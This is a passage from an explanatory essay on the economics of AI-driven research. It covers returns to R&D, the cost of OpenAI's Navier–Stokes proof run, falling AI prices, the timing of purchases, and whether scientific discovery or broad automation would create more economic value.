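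*ρ* = (*g*/*r*) / (*x*/*y*)

Here *g* is the growth rate of income per person, *x* is research spending per person and *y* is income per person. This is like the drug example with *T* equal to one year, applied to everything that research produces. For the United States, Jones and Summers use growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7% of income, which gives $13.30 of benefits for every dollar spent on research.

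They then correct this figure for several things it leaves out, one at a time.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar of research |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 |
| Benefits start 10 years after the research | $8.10 |
| Benefits start 20 years after the research | $4.90 |
| Businesses must also invest in new equipment to use the ideas (private net investment) | $5.30 |
| The same, counting all the extra capital per worker | $4.00 |
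| Official statistics overstate inflation by 0.65 points a year | $18.10 |
| Longer lives count as income, on cautious assumptions | $15.80 |

Jones and Summers conservatively estimate about $5 and think $10 or even $20 is plausible. Their method counts failed projects as well as successes, which studies of famous inventions usually don't. It also credits research with all productivity growth, though some comes from workers getting better at their jobs.

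The long delays matter for an AI scientist that does basic research. One study that Jones and Summers cite found a lag of about 20 years between academic research and higher productivity in the relevant industry. If a theorem yields $100 billion of benefits starting 20 years after its proof, *V* is only $37 billion on the day of the proof.

These figures are averages, but a buyer wants to know the return on the next dollar of research. Jones and Summers argue that the two may be close because people are bad at predicting which projects will succeed. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for new businesses had almost no relation to later returns. If people can't pick the best projects first, the projects they leave out may be nearly as good as the ones they fund. This is a reasonable argument for a larger research budget, but a weaker one for millions of AI researchers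 who all start work at once. Jones and Summers also consider models in which extra effort brings diminishing returns.

For medicine, *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) estimates what people would pay to live longer. It values a year of life at much more than a year's salary, because a year also includes leisure and because many things are worth more to people than they pay for them. For a man who earns $45,000 a year, the estimate is above $180,000. Summing such values over present and future Americans, the paper estimates that a permanent 1% fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion, and a cure about $50 trillion.

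At these values, even a small chance of success can justify spending billions of dollars. If an AI had one chance in a thousand of curing cancer ten years early, the attempt would be worth about $20 billion to Americans. No known AI run has cost close to that much. So a reliable AI scientist could be worth far more than anyone now charges, at least for research on major diseases.

However, Murphy and Topel's own example shows how easily such a calculation can go wrong. They consider spending an extra $100 billion on cancer research and treatment, with a one-in-five chance of cutting deaths by 1%. The expected benefit is a fifth of $500 billion, or $100 billion, so the programme breaks even. But this assumes the improvement would never happen without the programme. If it would have come ten years later anyway, the expected benefit falls to about $39 billion, and the programme loses $61 billion.

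They also point out that insured patients may use a treatment even when it costs more than it is worth to them, since others pay most of the bill. A discovery that looks valuable can then leave society worse off, so *V* has to be net of the cost of providing the treatment. But they also find that progress against one disease can make progress against another more valuable, because a patient who no longer dies of heart disease has more years to gain from a cancer cure. They calculate that falling death rates since 1970 made further progress about 18% more valuable. An AI scientist that succeeded against several diseases would therefore be worth more than the separate values of its discoveries suggest.

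### What share the buyer receives

The 2.2% in the drug example is economist William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate of the share of an innovation's value that innovators in the United States keep as profit. Nordhaus repeated the analysis in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), with separate estimates for major industries, and again found that companies capture only a very small fraction of the value. Competitors copy the innovation, prices fall, and customers get most of the benefit.

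This figure is probably too low for a company deciding whether to buy research. If each dollar of research brings $13.30 of benefits and the company paying for it keeps 2.2%, the company gets back 29 cents. Few businesses would keep doing research at that return. To break even, they would have to capture at least 7.5% of the benefits, or 20% if each dollar brings only $5. The two estimates may be hard to combine, because Nordhaus measures the profits from innovation, while Jones and Summers compare all productivity growth with all research spending, including the government's.

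A company that captured 7.5% of the example drug's value would gain about $1.5 billion, and one that captured 20% would gain $3.9 billion. Both amounts are much larger than $430 million but well below the $20 billion gain to society.

The share also differs by field. A patent lets a drug company charge high prices for years. Nobody can patent a theorem, so anyone can use it for free, though the person who proves it may get a prize or a better job.

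Governments and charities can justify paying more because they care about benefits to other people. A public fund could pay $5 billion for the drug in the example, far above the ceiling for a company that captures 2.2%, and it would still be a very good bargain for society. But governments usually count only the benefits to their own residents. Murphy and Topel's $50 trillion figure excludes benefits to anyone outside the United States, though a cure would presumably help people everywhere.

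### What OpenAI bought with the Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has a real cost to compare with these hypothetical ones. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It set its newest internal model to work on all the problems still open and some others it expected to be easier.

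OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question. Some tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down, with speeds growing without limit. One of the "easier" problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used its Codex software to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups.

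The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. About 88 hours after the first agents started, it found a proof based on a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) for Navier–Stokes and 300 billion for all the problems together. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated several million in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion tokens would cost a customer $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, 130 billion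 would cost $6.5 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

The price based on the larger number of tokens is fairer, because OpenAI didn't know in advance which problem its agents would solve. The failed attempts are part of the cost of the success, as they are in any estimate of cost per correct result. Neither figure includes the cost of training the model or of the earlier human research that the solution built on. Both OpenAI and a rival team relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two mathematicians were the heroes of the story.

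The prize for solving the problem is $1 million. OpenAI spent several times that amount and doesn't intend to claim the prize, so it must have wanted something else.

The theorem itself is unlikely to explain the spending, since it has no immediate practical consequences. OpenAI's run may also have saved little time, because Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had already solved a closely related Euler problem with AI and said they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. If the theorem is worth $100 million to the world and they would have finished the full problem within a year, the run was worth about $4.9 million. That is roughly what it cost, and OpenAI could capture almost none of that value from the mathematics. The estimate also excludes the harm that Tao worries about, which is that an AI solution would spoil the problem for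 human mathematicians. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him describing such questions as "lighthouses" for them.

OpenAI describes the run as a way to evaluate its model and to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. That is a plausible reason to pay for it, since an open problem can still test a model that gets nearly everything right on exams. The run was also a demonstration. Altman wrote that OpenAI had heard rumours about Anthropic's models and was "curious if ours could do it too", and Willison thinks the company saw an opportunity to show off its latest model. Several million dollars would be a modest advertising budget for a large company, and this result made news around the world.

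The run may have had drawbacks besides the computing bill. Buckmaster had used Codex for the research, and he asked whether his private drafts had helped OpenAI. The company says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios points out that scientists now have to ask whether these tools are safe to use for unpublished discoveries. If some decide they aren't, OpenAI will lose customers and research will lose a useful tool.

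OpenAI's decision therefore shows that a company may pay millions for evidence that its AI can prove a theorem, but it is little guide to what a buyer would pay for the theorem itself. Companies will have less reason to pay for such evidence as these proofs become common, because the hundredth famous theorem will attract much less attention than the first.

### Why the price falls below the value

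A course of penicillin can save a life and costs a few dollars. A product's value limits what people will pay for it, but competition between suppliers usually keeps the price far below that limit.

Suppose a drug company would pay up to $430 million for a result. One AI supplier can produce it for $5 million, and its closest rival would need $8 million. If the first supplier had no rival, it could charge nearly $430 million. With the rival, it can't charge more than about $8 million, although the result is still worth $430 million to the buyer, who keeps the other $422 million.

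AI companies have had such advantages only briefly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% every quarter, or about 13-fold each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level exam in physics, chemistry and biology. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

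The cost of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

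The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models, which anyone can download, threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies' new models are also becoming much cheaper to run at any given level of performance. If this is right, the leading company may often be the cheapest supplier too. It still can't charge more than the next supplier would, so its profit depends on how far behind the others are.

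Other estimates of the decline are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from researchers at MIT, found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues use a cautious figure of fourfold a year for the cost of computing, before any effect from price competition. Even at that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They expect AI work to become a commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers, and they imagine almost anyone being able to launch something like the Navier–Stokes run for a few dollars. If that run cost $6.5 million, its price would reach $5 in about five and a half years at the 13-fold rate, or about ten years at the fourfold rate.

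Benchmarks may exaggerate how quickly real research will get cheaper. Roodman and Bye say their numbers shouldn't be read as exact. A reader of their article objected that the price of finished work also includes failed attempts, checking and paying a person to approve the result, and expected that price to fall much more slowly. Another reader suggested that part of the price decline reflects investors subsidizing AI companies that have been selling at a loss.

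A buyer who is satisfied with last year's level of performance from an AI scientist will see its bills fall quickly, but one who always wants the best available may not see them fall at all. *The Price of Progress* reports that much of the recent improvement on difficult benchmarks came from using more costly models.

### When waiting is better

When prices are falling, waiting can save a lot of money. If a run costs $10 million now and the price falls 13-fold in a year, the same run will cost about $770,000 next year. Running it now is justified only if having the result a year earlier is worth at least the extra $9.2 million.

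How long to wait depends on how quickly the price falls. Suppose a result would save a manufacturer $1 million a year, and the run that would find it costs $10 million today. The table adds the price the manufacturer eventually pays to the savings it misses while waiting. It ignores interest and assumes nobody else finds the result first.

| When the manufacturer buys | Savings missed | Total cost if the price falls 13-fold a year | Total cost if it falls 4-fold a year |
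|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $0 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| In 1 year | $1 million | $1.8 million | $3.5 million |
| In 2 years | $2 million | $2.1 million | $2.6 million |
| In 3 years | $3 million | $3.0 million | $3.2 million |

The manufacturer should buy after one year at the faster rate and after two years at the slower rate. It should wait in both cases even though the result is worth $20 million at a 5% discount rate, which is twice the present price.

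The option to wait also lowers the maximum price for the drug company that captures 2.2%. It would gain $430 million by having the drug now instead of in ten years. But if it can buy the same run next year at a thirteenth of the price, buying now gets it the drug only one year sooner, which is worth $54 million to it. It should therefore pay no more than about $58 million now. For society as a whole, the maximum falls from $20 billion to about $2.6 billion.

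Waiting for a cheaper run would be a mistake if the run might find a cure for cancer. Murphy and Topel value a cure at $50 trillion. At that value, each year of delay costs Americans about $2.4 trillion. Even if a $10 million run had only one chance in a thousand of finding the cure, waiting a year would cost them $2.4 billion in expected benefits and save at most $10 million.

Waiting is less attractive when most of the money goes on things that AI doesn't make cheaper. Suppose a $10 million biology project consists of $2 million of AI work and $8 million of laboratory work. If the price of AI falls 13-fold in a year, the total falls only to about $8.2 million, so starting now is justified if having the results a year earlier is worth about $1.8 million. Buyers can therefore save most by waiting in fields such as mathematics, where AI results are also easiest to check.

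Waiting for lower prices also works less well if every customer does it. AI companies pay for better models partly with the money they earn from customers, so they would have less to spend on bringing prices down.

### Paying to be first

A buyer with a rival may be unable to wait. The first company to find a drug can patent it, and the first team to prove a theorem gets the credit. The ceiling on the price then has to include what the buyer would lose if the rival got there first.

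This can make a run worthwhile for the buyer even when it is wasteful for society. Suppose two AI companies are racing to solve a famous problem. Being first is worth $20 million in publicity to either company, and the world gains $2 million from having the solution a few months early. If each has an even chance of winning, each can justify spending up to $10 million. Together they may spend $20 million to produce a $2 million benefit, because most of what the winner gains is attention that would otherwise have gone to the loser. Jones and Summers list such "business stealing", along with duplicated work, among the reasons companies can do too much research, although they find that the benefits of research to others are much larger on average.

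Willison thinks that AI has made such races easier to start. In computer security, people can now set agents to look for a flaw in a program as soon as they hear a rumour that one exists. He asks whether news of an unpublished solution in mathematics could now lead others to spend millions of dollars trying to publish first. OpenAI's run began this way. A rumour suggests that a problem is solvable with current methods, which raises *q* for everyone who hears it. It also lowers *T*, since someone else is about to publish. A buyer who cared only about having the result would wait for it to come out.

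In codebreaking, speed can be worth paying for even to society, because defenders who find a weakness before attackers have time to replace the system. Genewein and colleagues predict that cheap AI will be good enough for most work, but they make an exception for such contests because each side needs models at least as good as its opponent's. Suppose a flaw would allow $50 billion of theft and criminals have a 10% chance of finding it within a year. Waiting for the price to fall would save the defenders about $9 million on a $10 million run, but the expected loss from theft would be $5 billion.

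Even so, a single bank might decide not to pay. If it stood to lose only a thousandth of the $50 billion, its expected loss would be $5 million, half the price of the run. It would then do better to hope that another bank paid for the search and shared the results.

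## Science or broad automation: where most of the economic value would come from

An AI that did ordinary work might create more value in total than one that only made discoveries, because far more people keep accounts, drive lorries, teach and build houses than work in laboratories. A single cure could still be worth trillions of dollars, even if research is a minor part of what AI adds to the economy. The leaders of several AI companies, however, expect science to matter most.

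### The case for research

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would achieve in 50 to 100. He says biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a large supply of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

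He reasons that the same people often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. This is weak evidence, since an early success also brings a scientist money, students and equipment. He also points out that many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists first noticed CRISPR in the DNA of bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI systems could work on them at once.

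Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against similar views in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They quote Demis Hassabis, who thinks AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". They also quote Sam Altman, who compares AI with the transistor, which spread throughout the economy, but expects AI's effect on science to "surpass everything else".

### What intelligence can't speed up

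Amodei doesn't think intelligence is enough by itself. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he asks what would similarly limit research if intelligence were plentiful.

| Limit | Amodei's example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another | Laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
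| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | None in general |
| Human institutions | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits | Better-run trials, or methods that need fewer of them |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

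He expects these limits to slow AI down a great deal at first and less as it finds ways around them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks he is still too cautious, because AI could put more thought into each obstacle than civilisation has ever put into any topic. This is a fair point about badly run trials, but it is less persuasive for a trial that measures survival after five years, which takes five years unless somebody finds an earlier sign that predicts survival.

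Such delays limit how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose a drug project takes 100 months, and AI can do 80 months of the work 1,000 times as fast. Those 80 months shrink to about two and a half days, but the other 20 months remain, so the whole project goes only about five times as fast.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Project length | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast | If AI is a million times as fast |
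|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1 months | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 5.1 months | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 1.1 months | 91 | 100 |

When AI covers 80% of a project's work, making the AI another thousand times faster barely speeds up the project, while extending it to 95% of the work makes the project nearly four times as fast. A threshold meant to predict faster science therefore has to include the share of the work that AI covers. The AI needs this breadth only within the field. In drug development, for example, it has to handle even the dull parts, such as ordering supplies and applying for approval.

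The table assumes that nobody puts more resources into the remaining work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lets a laboratory move its budget to wherever it helps most. In his model, the rate of progress depends on a power mean of the output *r* from each research task:

(average of *r*^*θ*)^(1/*θ*)

Fourati applied the same family of averages to AI's abilities. Jones cites estimates from hundreds of fields that put *θ* at about −1. This value corresponds to the harmonic mean, under which the slowest tasks matter most.

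If AI does 80% of a laboratory's work almost instantly and for free, progress becomes five times as fast, because only the remaining 20% takes time. The laboratory can also spend its whole budget on that 20%, which then gets five times as much money, so progress can become 25 times as fast. This further speedup is possible only where more money makes the remaining work go faster. Hiring five times as many technicians lets the laboratory run five times as many experiments, but it doesn't make cells grow faster.

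Jones starts from a field in which machines already do half the tasks and account for a third of the spending. If those machines became infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, progress would be four times as fast, and if they took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. AI can't speed up progress tenfold until it takes over about half of the human tasks, however clever it is. Jones concludes that even millions of AI geniuses would fall short of a tenfold speed-up if more than half of the tasks couldn't be done on a computer.

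He supports this with an example from his own field. A computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

### How research effort becomes progress

Jones's multiples describe only the initial speed-up. What happens next depends on whether new ideas become harder to find, which economists describe with an idea production function:

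d*A*/d*t* = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

*A* is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by the productivity it makes possible. *S* is research effort, and *α* is a constant. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *φ* describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, *λ* and *φ* are both 1, so a constant number of researchers keeps productivity growing at a constant percentage rate.

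*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The 2017 version estimates that, across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while productivity growth fell by almost half, so growth per researcher fell 41-fold.

Some growth models fit these findings with *λ* = 1 and *φ* = −2. The growth rate is then *αS*/*A*³, so each time productivity doubles, a country needs eight times as much research to maintain the same growth rate. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by 1,000 and effort then stayed at that level, growth would be 1,000 times as fast at first. It would return to its old rate once productivity had risen tenfold, because 10³ is 1,000. A tenfold rise would transform any economy, but sustaining faster growth would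 require research effort to keep rising.

The initial burst is also unrealistically fast. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell points out in an Epoch AI podcast that engineers can improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes, no matter how many of them work on it.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that diagnosis in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They studied four decades of data on American firms and found that patents per unit of research are increasing. The relationship between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady, which is evidence that firms aren't simply patenting smaller ideas. The growth that patents don't explain has declined. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests that ideas may be spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, or that an ageing population and political lobbying may be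 holding firms back. If so, millions of AI researchers would add ideas to an economy that is already slow to use them.

### The case for broad automation

Erdil and Barnett accept that an AI used only for research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they deny that research would be its most valuable use.

American output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that growth came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more equipment. Another 0.8 points came from total factor productivity, the growth that remains after statisticians account for equipment and workers' skills. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 of those points to research by private firms. Government-funded research is only about a quarter of all research spending, but its benefits spread more widely, and Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) attribute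 a quarter of total factor productivity growth to it, or another 0.2 points. Research therefore accounts for about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly a fifth. Better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

This estimate probably understates research's contribution. When a firm replaces its typewriters with computers, the statistics count much of the gain as capital deepening, though someone had to invent the computers first. Jones and Summers, by contrast, credit research with all productivity growth. If research is responsible for only 0.4 points of that growth, their baseline benefit of $13.30 per dollar of research falls to about $3.

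Erdil and Barnett then compare the effects of more research and more labour on output. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which they estimate is five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Even if research causes all growth in total factor productivity, they calculate that its effect would be only half that of labour. They add that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

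That last figure supports their case less than they suggest. In a country with 2,000 ordinary workers and 100 researchers, one extra AI researcher would increase research by 1%, which on their figures would eventually raise output by 0.12%. One extra AI doing ordinary work would increase labour by 0.05% and raise output by 0.03%. The first AI workers would thus raise output four times as much by doing research. This advantage shrinks as more of them join, and the best long-run split is one researcher for every five ordinary workers. So most AIs should do ordinary work, as Erdil and Barnett claim, but the share doing research should be much larger than the one worker in 21 in this example.

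The market may not produce that split, because a company keeps only a small part of the value of its discoveries. Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to earn more from software that can do standard office work than from models that reason like Nobel laureates.

Their other main argument is that an AI able to replace researchers could replace most other workers too. They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six, such as writing papers and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The others include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials, which require manual skill, and running a study, which requires long-term planning and coordination. An AI with all these abilities could also do many routine jobs, so they expect most of those jobs to be automated before researchers'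 jobs are.

Erdil and Barnett guessed the labels themselves, and relied on GPT-4.5's guesses for a wider set of 12 research occupations. They also assume that AI has to do everything itself. But Amodei's AI biologist could tell human assistants which experiments to run, as a professor does with graduate students. It would transform the scientist's job without being able to replace a laboratory technician or a cleaner, although the assistants would limit how fast it could work.

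### Which replies succeed

Critics have replied that AI companies have good reasons to automate their own research early. Their researchers are expensive, work mostly on computers and face few regulations, and the companies have detailed records of how those researchers work. Failures also matter less in research than in surgery, since one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones.

Events partly support this reply. By late 2026, a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and AI was choosing AI experiments more efficiently than experts, while the best model still failed most projects on the Remote Labor Index. So these advances in mathematics and AI research came before AI could automate most ordinary remote work. The reply is much weaker for biology, where AI still depends on people or robots to handle samples.

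Another reply is that output statistics miss much of what research achieves. A cheap drug that adds ten years to somebody's life may barely affect GDP. This is a valid objection to Erdil and Barnett's evidence, because they say broad automation would be more valuable *socially* as well as economically, but their figures cover only measured output. Murphy and Topel value a cancer cure at $50 trillion, which is more than the US economy produces in a year. But this doesn't prove that research is worth more than automation, which could also improve health by making nursing and surgery cheaper.

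Trammell gives a reason to doubt the statistics even for ordinary goods. In an economy that produces only horses, GDP grows without limit as the number of horses does, but people may never be as well off as a middle-class American, who has medicine, music and a laptop. Automation without new inventions would produce more of what people already have, and they would eventually have enough of it. This is a strong argument for research, though existing goods such as housing and childcare are still scarce enough for automation to do a great deal of good first.

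Some critics argue that research on chips, weapons and cyberattacks would increase a country's power more than a larger economy would. That may be true, but it doesn't affect which use of AI creates more economic value.

The most important reply is that AI research can speed itself up. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software further. Erdil and Barnett earlier estimated that this loop was about as likely as not to produce runaway progress if research needed only thinking. They now consider runaway progress unlikely because AI research also needs experiments, which use up computing power.

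How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is below 1, no amount of thinking can fully make up for a shortage of experiments. Erdil and Barnett mention an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, and thinking and experiments each made up half the cost, unlimited thinking would make research only about five times as productive.

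Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini who guessed that ten times the computing power would make the programme about five times as fast. AI systems that do research run on the same chips that experiments need, so the magazine concludes that a company shouldn't run them unless their ideas are better than those of its human researchers.

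That condition now looks easier to meet. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' scores with less than half the chip time, so good judgement can replace some experiments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the related objection that AI would run short of training data. It concludes that a shortage would slow the feedback but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

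*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets out what the loop requires. Efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run, and capability determines how much of the research they can do. The paper calculates a rate of return for each, which is the number of times efficiency or capability doubles when total research effort doubles. If either return stays below one, growth eventually slows. Without gains in capability, progress has to wait for the humans who do the remaining tasks. The number of AI researchers stays fixed without gains in efficiency, while ideas get harder to find.

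Nobody has measured these returns well enough to say whether the loop would keep accelerating, so this reply is plausible but unproven. Even if it is right, research would cause the boom by producing cheap AI that can do almost any job, and most of the measured value might then come from AI doing those jobs.

### What the growth models predict

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones of Stanford (not Benjamin Jones) and Tonetti (2026) model the automation of ordinary work and research together. They divide the economy into tasks that either people or machines can do, and assume that *σ* is 0.3, which makes every task a "weak link" that can hold back the others.

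They first ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy. Output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

| Elasticity *σ* | Gain from automating software (2% of GDP) | Gain from automating half of all labour (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

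They estimate that cognitive work makes up roughly half of all labour. They give the gain at 0.3 as 18%, though the formula gives 19%. In a $30 trillion economy, 19% is $5.7 trillion a year, which has a present value of $114 trillion at a 5% discount rate. That is more than twice Murphy and Topel's figure for a cancer cure, although their figure is in older dollars. Cures for several major diseases could plausibly be worth as much as the automation.

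The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and be equally productive there, the gain would be as high as 78%. A former accountant may not make a good electrician, so the true figure is probably between the formula's result and 78%.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time, with each advance helping to produce the ideas behind the next. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless people always have to do some essential tasks, incomes in this scenario become infinite before 2060, which can't literally happen.

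If people always had to do the last 5% of tasks, infinite productivity at the other 95% would raise output only about 3.6-fold. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

History also suggests that most of the gain from automation has come from using machines for more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over new tasks, American business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity.

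The evidence behind these numbers is thin. Jones and Tonetti call them preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate when each task was automated. They calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation happened at half the estimated pace, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Full automation may also cost more than it is worth. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the last improvements in an AI's accuracy are disproportionately expensive, so for many tasks the cheapest arrangement is to let AI do part of the work and people the rest. The weak links would then remain even after AI became able to remove them. But AI prices are falling so fast that the cheapest arrangement may be different in five years.

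### Why economists disagree so much

Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the data and estimated 0.7 points. By contrast, Epoch AI's GATE model predicts roughly 30% additional growth a year by default, according to *On Not Feeling the AGI*, which criticizes the model for ignoring regulation and social resistance.

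| Forecast | What AI does | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Some existing tasks, with no effect on science | Under 0.1 points extra a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Much the same, with different data | 0.7 points extra a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, business pace | Gradually takes over work and research | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Inference Magazine | Part of cognitive work | 3 to 9 points extra a year |
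| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | Quickly takes over work and research | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| GATE | Approaches full automation without legal or social friction | About 30 points extra a year |

Much of the gap between the forecasts comes from what each one covers. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) points out that Acemoglu left out scientific advances because he thought large ones unlikely within ten years. AI's results in mathematics have made that assumption look too cautious, but theorems do little for productivity in the short run, so his forecast could still be close to right.

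The way a model combines tasks can matter even more. Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivity of four research stages (asking a question, forming an idea, designing a test and running it), so a tenfold improvement at any one stage makes the whole process ten times as productive. With a harmonic mean of four equal stages, the same improvement would make it only 1.3 times as productive.

Small differences in feedback can have huge effects too. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, *Φ*. If it is below 1 and the population grows at a rate *n*, income per person eventually grows at a rate of

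*Φn* / (1 − *Φ*)

With population growth of 1%, a *Φ* of 0.90 gives long-run growth of 9% a year, and 0.95, their figure for American business, gives 19%. Growth explodes if *Φ* is above 1, and no existing data could reliably distinguish 0.95 from 1.05. Even at 0.95, the economy takes more than a century to approach its long-run rate, so the same model predicts growth of only 2.5% in 2075. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

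Adoption takes time as well. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes research on earlier technologies which found that firms had to spend heavily on reorganising their work before the gains showed up in the statistics. In the United States, electricity took nearly four decades after the first commercial power station to overtake steam.

Better measurements could narrow the range. Benjamin Jones suggests breaking real research projects into tasks and recording which ones AI does more cheaply than people. PaperBench, which tests whether AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, already divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. Researchers could then give some teams much more help with a single task and measure how much sooner they finish the whole project. Finishing barely sooner would be direct evidence of a strong bottleneck.
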